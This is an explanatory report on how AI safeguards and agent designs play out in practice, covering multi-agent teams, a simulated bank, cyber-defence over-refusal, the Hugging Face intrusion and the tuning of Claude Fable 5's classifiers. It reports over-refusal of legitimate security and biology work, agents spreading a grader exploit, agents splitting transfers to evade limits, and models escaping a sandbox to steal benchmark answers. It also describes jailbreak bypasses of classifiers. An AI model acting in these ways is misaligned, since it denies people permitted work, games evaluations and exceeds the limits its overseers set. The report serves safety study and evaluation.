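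With search off, the website was less accurate than the programming interface on both sets of questions, but only by 2 or 3 percentage points. Turning search on reduced accuracy by up to 8 points and, on one set, reversed which did better. Up to 21% of questions got inconsistent answers when repeated, and ChatGPT often answered questions in one setting that it declined in another. Encarnación and colleagues tested just one model, and choosing the wrong option in a safety quiz isn't the same as helping someone do harm. Still, safety testers usually use the programming interface, while most people use the website. An 8-point change is large enough to matter when a developer compares two models with similar scores.

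### Agents in teams

Safe behaviour can also fail to carry over when a product divides a job among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two programming tasks, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

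No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving more patients and saving more money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient on average.

A single agent did the whole job, while in the team a project manager split it into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. All nine agents ran on the same model, and none had instructions to cause trouble. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a difference of 59 percentage points. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 percentage point.

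The pattern was different on the second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. The two tasks together therefore don't show that more capable models make more dangerous teams. Results from testing a model alone, or even from testing a team on one task, are weak evidence of how a team will do on another task.

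Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people in a group may fail to help in an emergency. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. Even when a coder noticed, the team was less likely to try to fix the problem. Developers train agents to stick to their assigned task, and an agent that ignores those limits can do damage of its own, but if every coder stays within its own part, none of them checks the whole program.

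Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 points more sepsis cases than teams. The difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. This fits their explanation well, but the labels for these behaviours may be biased. Another Claude model assigned them from the agents' transcripts, and it had each program's results from the start. It had to support each label with a quotation, but the results may still have led it to search more thoroughly for failures in the runs that went badly. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

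Having coders review each other's work did not consistently close the gap, nor did telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system or telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, raising the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 points over the ordinary team. Having the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work added about 15 points on its own, apparently by making the coders more cautious and not by making them test more. The two together added about 32 points and were the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks, though even with both, Opus 4.6's team trailed the single agent by 8 points on the news task. Catching more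 sepsis cases also meant spending more, so the remedies roughly restored the single agent's balance between patients and costs.

A similar remedy, adding an independent ethics lead, worked when teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for clients with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, the team's proposals scored worse on ethics than a single agent's, but they scored better than the single agent's once the ethics lead was added. For most of the other models, the initial gap between team and single agent was smaller. Since all the agents in these experiments were Claude models, it isn't clear whether teams built on other companies' models would respond the same way.

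Agents can also learn bad behaviour from each other. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which a group of agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 mathematics problems when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the group's shared library of notes, and 27 minutes later the agents had "solved" the remaining 34. About 9% of the agents used the exploit readily and 5% after hesitating. Another 24% refused and took steps such as raising the alarm, but this didn't protect the group's results. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports a more serious case, in which OpenAI agents reasoned that they should continue a real cyberattack because their peers already had.

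The shared notes in the DeepMind study were a form of memory and made the problem worse, but a lack of memory can also be dangerous. Bau Lab (2026) describes an agent that had no earlier context when an impostor contacted it through a new channel. It accepted the impostor as its owner and let them take over the system. Another agent in the same project rejected more than 14 attempts to inject malicious instructions. These are individual cases, so they can't show how often either outcome occurs.

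### Attempts and effects

An agent that tries to do something dangerous may not succeed, because the surrounding system can check each tool call before running it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley's *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (March 2026) measured attempts and their effects separately in a simulated bank. The bank's rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received the same requests in three settings: without tools, with tools and a barrier that blocked forbidden transfers, and with tools but no barrier.

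Some requests were plain, while others involved arithmetic, ambiguous wording, a claim of authority or an emergency, and none was a jailbreak. Llama never broke the rules in its answers without tools, but with tools it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63% of the plain cases and 82% of those with arithmetic. Mistral followed the rules in all the plain cases but broke them in 57% of those with arithmetic. In one example, a model without tools declined to transfer $2,000 because of the limit, but with tools and no barrier it made two transfers of $1,000.

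Part of this contrast arises because a model without tools can't transfer money, whatever it writes. Without tools, Mistral also gave rule-breaking advice in 18% of the arithmetic cases, so some of its later violations may reflect a poor grasp of the rules. Llama's results are harder to explain that way.

For Llama's arithmetic cases, the paper reports that the model tried to make a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases (the attempt rate) and that the transfer went through in 41% (the effect rate). The gap probably comes from the design of the experiment, not from Llama holding back or failing in half of its attempts. According to the paper, the attempt rate comes from the runs with the barrier and the effect rate from the runs without it. But there were 50 runs of each kind, and 41% of 50 is 20.5, which isn't a whole number of runs. The figures make sense if both rates cover all 100 runs. In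 that case, Llama attempted 82 forbidden transfers, and the 41 that went through were all in the runs without the barrier.

The barrier therefore seems to account for the whole difference, and this leads to the main objection to judging safety by outcomes. With a perfect barrier in place, the number of forbidden transfers is zero whether the model attempts them constantly or never. Someone who looked only at the bank's losses would see no difference between the two models. Roughly,

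effect rate = attempt rate × share of attempts that the barrier misses.

Suppose one agent attempts a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases and another in 1%. As long as a barrier blocks every attempt, both have an effect rate of zero. If a software update then makes the barrier miss one attempt in 100, the first agent will complete 820 forbidden transfers in 100,000 cases and the second will complete 10.

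Real barriers are also unlikely to miss the same share of attempts for every agent. The barrier in the simulated bank could detect every forbidden action, but one that checked only the size of each payment would have let both $1,000 transfers through and recorded no attempt. A low count of blocked calls can therefore mean either that an agent follows the rules or that it has found a way round them, and someone has to examine the completed actions to find out which.

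People who favor outcome measures can reply that the barrier is part of the deployed system, and that a blocked transfer costs the bank's customers nothing. That is a good reason to use the effect rate to measure how much harm the system lets through with its present barriers. It is the right rate for comparing two finished systems or deciding whether a new barrier works. A developer needs the attempt rate, which shows how much the system's safety depends on its barriers, before removing a check, giving the agent a new tool or putting the same model into a product with weaker protection.

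The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the 82% is not an estimate of how often agents break rules in ordinary use. Neither rate measures whether an agent is useful. An agent that never calls a tool would score zero on both, so a tester also needs to know how many legitimate tasks an agent completes.

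## Do safety measures cause defenders to miss threats?

Security work is a legitimate use of AI that safeguards are especially likely to block, because defenders handle the same words and code as attackers. A block could then lead to a missed detection, as it did for the invented bank analyst with the suspicious script. For a safeguard to cause a missed threat in real life, several things have to happen:

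1. An analyst gives a model material from an attack, or asks how an attacker's technique works.
2. The safeguard reacts to the resemblance between this request and an attacker's, and blocks it.
3. The analyst doesn't find a workaround in time.
4. The analyst then misses a threat that the model's answer would have revealed, or finds it too late.

There is good evidence that safeguards block defenders, but much less evidence about what threats defenders miss as a result. The same refusal rate can lead to very different amounts of harm. Suppose analysts ask a model about 1,000 real threats and a safeguard blocks 12% of the requests. If the analysts give up on one in ten of the blocked requests, and the model's answers would have exposed half of those threats, the safeguard causes six missed threats. If they give up on one in 100, it causes fewer than one.

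### A student cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of how often models refuse defenders. It analyses 2,390 single exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Because the students had permission to do this work, the paper counts every refusal as an over-refusal.

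| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| With an offensive term | 30.5% |
| Without an offensive term | 11.2% |
| User states their authority | 21.8% |
| User doesn't state their authority | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The offensive terms were eleven words that both attackers and defenders use, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". System hardening means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

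The models refused requests containing an offensive term almost three times as often as other requests. But the published rates imply that only about 5% of requests contained one of these terms, so nearly nine in ten refusals happened without them. Campbell and colleagues think the models react to a broader resemblance in meaning. To test this, they converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and trained a program to predict refusals from those numbers. Given one refused request and one answered request, the program would pick out the refused one about 83% of the time. A program using only whether a request contained offensive terms or a statement of authority would do so 57% of the time, where 50% is chance. The comparison favors the first program a little, because too few requests contained the terms for the second to predict most refusals.

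Models more often refused students who said they had permission, for example by mentioning that they were on the "blue team" of defenders. Attackers often falsely claim permission, so training may have made models more likely to refuse people who make this claim. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers had these statements removed. If they reworded only the prompts that models had refused, as the paper's description suggests, part of the drop may be due to chance, because a model sometimes answers a request it refused the first time.

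The highest rate in the study, 50%, was for prompts with both an offensive term and a statement of authority. The other published rates imply that there were only about ten such prompts, so the 50% figure is very uncertain.

Some of the refusals are also easier to defend than the researchers acknowledge. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, as practice for a competition. The student may have had a good reason, but this is the kind of program attackers use.

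A more serious problem is how the study counted refusals. Software searched the answers for telltale phrases and counted any match as a refusal. Some phrases clearly indicate a refusal, such as "I can't help", but the list also included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". An answer that correctly warned a student about a potentially malicious file would count as a refusal. This probably inflated the refusal rate for malware analysis in particular. It may also help explain the surprisingly high rate for system hardening, which is purely defensive but often involves advice about dangerous settings.

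Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% of them to be refusals, while the software counted 50%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but that may not be true of the overall rate. The researchers and the software classified 80% of the answers the same way, so the researchers must have confirmed 65 of the software's 100 refusals and found 5 more among the other 100 answers. A random sample of the competition data should have contained about 24 apparent refusals, not 100, so the sample was probably chosen another way. If it deliberately contained equal numbers of apparent refusals and other answers, correcting both kinds of error would leave the overall rate at about 12%, because the software's false alarms and missed refusals would roughly cancel out. The rates for particular tasks could still be badly wrong.

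The study does not measure missed attacks. Each record is a single exchange, so the records don't show whether a student reworded the question, asked a teammate or gave up. The paper's methods section describes a correlation between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, which would have been closer to a measure of real effects. But neither the paper nor Campbell's (2026) summary for general readers, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, reports the result. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because a team under heavy attack would probably ask more alarming questions and also score worse.

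Newer models still block some of this work. A DeepLearning.AI letter, *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Fable 5 wouldn't proofread his article and passed the job to a less capable model. These are anecdotes, and people rarely write about requests that a model answered. The attack Willison describes is better documented.

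### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of its internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's servers. It then collected login credentials and spread through several groups of internal machines over a weekend.

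The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. To work out what the agent had done, staff had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. They first gave this job to leading commercial models, but the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work", according to the company's later account, as reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

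Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Staff used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model themselves also meant that they didn't have to send logs containing stolen credentials outside the company.

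The kind of block that Campbell and colleagues found in a competition also happened in a real emergency, with current models. But Hugging Face found a workaround, and how much time it lost to the block is unknown. The "hours" are compared with the usual pace of such investigations, not with the time Opus or Fable would have needed. The disclosure doesn't include how long staff spent on the blocked requests or on getting GLM-5.2 ready. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, says the change of model delayed the response, but gives no figure.

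Even a short delay can matter when the attacker is a machine. The agent took 7,677 of its roughly 17,600 actions on 11 July, or about 320 an hour, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by a firm that offers security support. Most of the agent's actions failed, though, and the disclosure doesn't make clear whether it was still inside when the safeguards blocked the analysis.

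It is also unknown whether the block caused Hugging Face to miss anything, but there is no sign that it did. The company detected the intrusion before the safeguards blocked its work, and it then used GLM-5.2 to do that work. It could have caught the agent earlier, but refusals weren't the reason it didn't. According to noze, several security tools produced warnings during the attack, but the company's systems didn't connect them or give them enough priority. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

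Other victims might fare worse than Hugging Face, which already works with open-weight models and has the computers to run them. A hospital with two IT staff probably couldn't set up a replacement for a blocked model in the middle of an attack, and might have to go through the logs by hand. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves, and to test it, before they need it.

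### What the incident says about safeguards

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of the ability to exploit software flaws. It had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that normally stop dangerous hacking in order to measure their full ability. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

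OpenAI's later technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. It had an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected unusual network scanning. Staff traced the scanning to agents taking the same benchmark, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Here the defenders had the relevant information but misjudged it, and no safeguard had hindered them.

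Several people took the incident as evidence against strict safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models will do. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called closed models dangerous to rely on during an attack, though his business depends on open ones. Willison thinks such restrictions risk making people less safe.

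Hugging Face is more cautious in its disclosure, writing that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This seems right, because the incident shows that safeguards can hinder defenders, but not how many attacks they prevent. The attack also came from models whose safeguards were off. According to OpenAI, the protections in its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, stronger safeguards on the attacking models would have helped Hugging Face more than weaker ones on the models it used for defence.

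An AI company can also try to block attackers without blocking defenders. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cybersecurity, and Anthropic publishes a list of permitted security uses. Checking users in advance could work better than relying on what they say in a prompt, since the students' claims that they were authorised seem to have done them more harm than good. But a defender that joins a trusted access programme only after an attack won't have had that access during the attack, when it was most useful.

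### When nobody notices the refusal

An analyst who reads a refusal knows that the question is still open, but an automated system may carry on as if it had been answered. Campbell and colleagues describe an agent that detects an intrusion, analyses the malware and secures the computer. If the model inside it refuses to analyse the malware, the agent might skip that step and report that the job is done. They didn't test any agents, so this is a prediction. A well-designed system could avoid the problem. For example, Cisco Talos recommends software that detects refusals and sends those requests to another model.

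Attackers have started to look for ways to exploit refusals. The security company ESET found a malicious file that a hacking group had designed to make an AI scanner refuse to inspect it. ESET doesn't report that the trick worked. It advises companies to check further when a model gives no answer, and never to let a single model decide that code is safe.

The effect of a refusal therefore depends on what the surrounding software does next. Let *r* be the share of harmful items on which a system gives no verdict, *u* the share of those that the software then lets through, and *m* the share that the system misses among the harmful items it does judge. Then

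miss rate = *ru* + (1 − *r*)*m*.

Suppose an AI model that scans files refuses to judge 5% of malicious files and misses 10% of the rest. If the software treats refused files as safe, 14.5% of malicious files get through. If it sends them all to a person who judges them correctly, 9.5% get through. The model and its refusal rate are the same in both cases.

### Moderators that must read harmful text

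Content moderation raises the same problem outside security. Online services such as social media sites use language models to decide which posts break their rules. A model that refused to engage with threats or racist insults would be useless for this job. In practice, most missed detections in moderation seem to have a more ordinary cause than refusal.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark from September, tested six general-purpose models and four safeguard classifiers, or "guards". The guards judged about 200 items from each of six existing test sets, split roughly evenly between harmful and harmless.

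| System | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Average of the general-purpose models | 18.2% | 32.9% |

Refusals explain almost none of these misses. The guards choose between two fixed labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", so they can't decline to judge. The general-purpose models could have declined, but all except 2 of their 8,388 answers contained a usable verdict. So *r* in the formula above was close to zero, and the misses were ordinary classifier errors.

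ShieldGemma's high miss rate comes partly from its rules, which cover only four types of harm. One of the test sets, BeaverTails, uses fourteen categories, and ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items there. A company that needed it only for the four types it covers might get much better results. Aegis and WildGuard had an advantage because their training data overlapped with one test set each.

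A system that misses few harmful posts can also flag many harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful, and the systems make errors at the same rates as in Hu's tests. ShieldGemma would miss about 50 harmful posts and flag 376 harmless ones. WildGuard would miss only 11 but flag about 1,297 harmless ones. WildGuard would be the better choice only if missing a harmful post were more than about 23 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. That is plausible for a credible death threat but less so for a mild insult.

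Safety training could affect moderation even without refusals, by making a model so cautious that it flags nearly everything. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed only 8% of harmful ones, but much of this apparent caution was probably a bias towards the letter A. The model had to answer A for "flag" or B for "do not flag", and when Hu swapped the letters, its false alarms on one test set fell from 97% to 33%.

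Most of the general-purpose models in these tests were small and several generations old, so a newer commercial model with stricter safeguards might decline more often. Some researchers would like models to be stricter. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to do harmless tasks, such as translating or summarising, on 1,357 harmful texts. They counted a response as a failure if the model carried on and produced harmful text. For translation, the models failed on 51.2% of the texts on average. They point out that one professional code requires human translators to turn down work that could harm the public.

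This standard is wrong for a moderator who must decide whether a post in an unfamiliar language calls for violence, though it makes sense for someone who wants bomb-making instructions in another language. The moderator needs an accurate translation of the very text the model would refuse to translate. Chu and colleagues found that telling models to check for harmful content first made harmful output much rarer. A developer who built that check into every product would probably reduce misuse, but a moderation team would then need an exemption, or a different model, to read the posts it has to judge.

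## What happened when Anthropic tuned the safeguards on Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic faced a much larger version of this trade-off in the summer of 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and then repeatedly changed the model's safeguards over three months. It explained most of the changes as it made them, so the case is unusually well documented. But nearly all of the figures come from Anthropic, and people often misinterpreted them.

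### The launch in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model as two products. Mythos 5, without most of its cybersecurity safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that protect important software. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on Claude's answers. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic described the safeguards as conservative and said they triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions.

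Another safeguard made Fable 5 give less effective help to people developing advanced language models, without telling them. According to Willison, Anthropic had disclosed this only in its system card, the technical report on the model. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback. Hidden safeguards are especially hard to judge by their effects, because users who don't know about a block can't report it or look for a workaround.

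Anthropic blocked almost everything in biology. It explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that beneficial and harmful research can look very similar. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so Anthropic released it with a crude one. As a result, programmers and lawyers got the model sooner, but biologists mostly got Opus 4.8.

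### Why block requests that are probably harmless?

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests it believed were harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it calls this a safety margin, meaning a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier Claude model.

A classifier can only estimate how likely a request is to be harmful, and its two possible mistakes have very different costs. The rule for refusing a whole kind of request also works for a single one. If *q* is the estimated chance that the request is harmful, *H* the harm that a correct block prevents and *B* the benefit lost through a mistaken one, blocking makes sense when

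*q* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If *H* is 10,000 times as large as *B*, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. It would then block many requests that it was 99.9% sure were innocent.

Because of the fallback, an honest user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so *B* is only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. A criminal may get help from Opus 4.8 too, so *H* is only the extra harm that Fable's help would allow. On a task that both models do equally well, blocking Fable barely affects honest users and prevents little harm.

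A wide margin also limits which harmful requests a jailbreak can get past a classifier. Suppose the classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, harmful requests score at least 80, and a jailbreak makes any request look 20 points safer. If the classifier blocks at 80, the jailbreak lets through harmful requests that would have scored 80 to 99. If it blocks at 50, the jailbreak lets through only requests that would have scored 50 to 69, none of them harmful. Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so it wants most jailbreaks to let through only requests within the margin.

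### The suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the US could do this, foreign adversaries could too. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

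Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. It had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, also thought other leading models would find the same bugs.

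Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

By Anthropic's own account, the 99% figure is for blocking something that wasn't very dangerous. If an attacker could get the same result from Haiku 4.5, blocking it in Fable prevented almost no harm, while programmers had to deal with extra false alarms every day. The new classifier may still have been worthwhile because it probably helped Anthropic get the model back to its customers, but that benefit is separate from reducing cyberattacks.

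### Scoring a bypass by what it adds

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide how serious a bypass was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale it had been developing with industry partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily attackers could learn about it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors.

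The scale is a counterfactual measure because it compares what an attacker can do using the bypass with what the attacker could have done anyway. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else did would have been severe, but the same bypass would score 0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw. A test that counts only successful bypasses would record one failure in each case.

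Amazon's bypass would apparently also score 0, if Anthropic's tests of the other models were right. This suggests that the scale could prevent some overreactions, but its scores would depend heavily on the choice of comparison. A developer that scores bypasses of its own product can make them look harmless by comparing them with the strongest tools it can find. The comparison also gets easier to pass with every new release, so the scale has the same weakness as marginal risk, which is that small increases in risk can add up.

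The draft has no matching scale for wrong blocks. One could score them the same way, by how much worse off a blocked defender is with the best alternative. A wrong block would score close to 0 if it sent a programmer to an equally good model, and very high if it left a hospital without help during an attack.

### The written policy and the complaints

Along with the draft scale, Anthropic published the policy behind its cybersecurity classifiers. It has four categories:

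| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Log analysis, incident response, analysing malware, debugging | Allow |

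Dual-use capabilities help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic's policy is reasonable in principle, but parts of it are hard to enforce. For example, Anthropic wanted to block searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss, while allowing some searches for flaws that are easier to find. This is difficult because nobody can know which kind of flaw a search will find until it has finished.

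Users reported blocks well outside the categories Anthropic meant to restrict. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM X-Force, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything loosely related to security, including "reading a blog post", according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Varin Khera of the security company SECStrike.ai said that ordinary defensive terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a publicly known flaw, often triggered the fallback. Both were describing the launch version, before Anthropic had published its policy, but the classifier Anthropic added in July was stricter. Later that month, safeguards on Fable and Opus blocked much of Hugging Face's analysis of a real attack, although Anthropic lists both log analysis and incident response as benign.

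In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the July classifier mostly hurt defenders, because routine coding and debugging are their daily work. She points out that attackers could carry on with other models.

However, Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, saw no safety refusals when it tested Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks soon after the launch. The safeguards may have been less likely to flag requests to write secure code than questions about known flaws. Endor Labs may also have missed some fallbacks to Opus 4.8 if it looked only for refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded these switches in a separate log and not in the answer itself.

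These reports can't show how often Fable blocked legitimate work, but they show that it sometimes blocked requests on the benign list. Anthropic acknowledges this and attributes the blocks to the safety margin.

### The updates in August and September

A developer can reduce false alarms by shrinking the safety margin or by improving the classifier's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Only an improved classifier does this without also letting more harmful requests through.

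In the August update to the biology safeguards, Anthropic seems to have both improved the classifier's accuracy and accepted more risk. After consulting internal and external experts, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch and retrained it on new examples. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no figure for harmful requests missed before and after the update. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop.

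The improvement also mainly helped people with everyday questions, so the 85% average would overstate the benefit to a virologist. A patient could now ask Fable to interpret a blood test, but requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then Opus 5.

Even after the update, the amount of blocking depended on the harness, the software surrounding the model. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1, the next version, on several sets of biology tasks. On one set, it refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi but only 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 mostly showed the opposite pattern, with more refusals in Claude Code than in Pi.

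Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It had made the classifiers more precise, and it had also changed the rules to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, which defenders usually have. Fable 5.1 still couldn't develop exploits or look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's task.

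In June, the US government restricted Fable 5 after a report that someone had got it to find software flaws. Less than three months later, Anthropic let everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for them. Either the original block was too broad, or Anthropic had become willing to accept a risk that had worried the government. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could already do the same work supports the first explanation.

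Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 contains better evidence that the classifiers themselves improved. Anthropic sampled real security-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, though still more than Opus 5's. Using Opus sessions made sense because security workers may have stopped sending such requests to Fable. But the language model applied Anthropic's policy when it chose the defensive sessions, so the test can show only that the classifiers now follow the policy more closely, not whether the policy is right.

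Fable 5.1 didn't seem less resistant to attack than Fable 5. It held up about as well against an automated attacker that could make up to 400 attempts at each task. One outside firm worked on Fable 5.1 for roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. Another firm's automated attacker got useful information on only 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Anthropic commissioned this work, and an attacker with more time might do better. Still, these results and the drop in wrongly blocked requests suggest that Anthropic did more than shrink the margin.

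### How people misread the numbers

In an interview comment published in *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026), Khera also said that Anthropic had reported "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" for Fable 5. A false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a classifier wrongly flags, but Anthropic had reported that fewer than 5% of sessions included a fallback, whether correct or mistaken.

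Including the correct blocks may not have changed the figure much, since serious attackers are rare and most fallbacks probably affected honest users. A bigger problem is that the average includes people who never mention security or biology. If 4% of sessions concerned those subjects and the safeguards interrupted every one, the fallback rate would be 4% overall but 100% for a security analyst. This could explain why Khera's company saw many more fallbacks in its own tests than the 5% figure had led him to expect.

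Three published figures for Fable 5 show how far apart such rates can be:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | Harmless test prompts that the model declined, without its production classifiers |
| Under 5% | Real sessions with at least one fallback |
| Nearly 100% | Refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions in Vals AI's tests |

All three figures can be correct at once. The 0.01% comes from the system card for Fable 5.1, which includes Fable 5 for comparison. It is an accurate over-refusal rate for the model alone, but it is almost useless to a biologist choosing a product because it leaves out the classifiers, which did most of the blocking.

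The 60% figure for Fable 5.1 has a similar problem. Anthropic's announcement used it for both a fall in interventions and a fall in false positives, and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* repeated it as a fall in false positives. These two percentages would usually differ. Suppose that, of 100 interventions by the old safeguards, 10 were against real attacks, 30 were against searches for vulnerabilities that the old rules prohibited, and 60 were false positives. If the new rules permit those searches and a better classifier halves the false positives, 40 interventions remain, which is a 60% fall in interventions but only a 50% fall in false positives.

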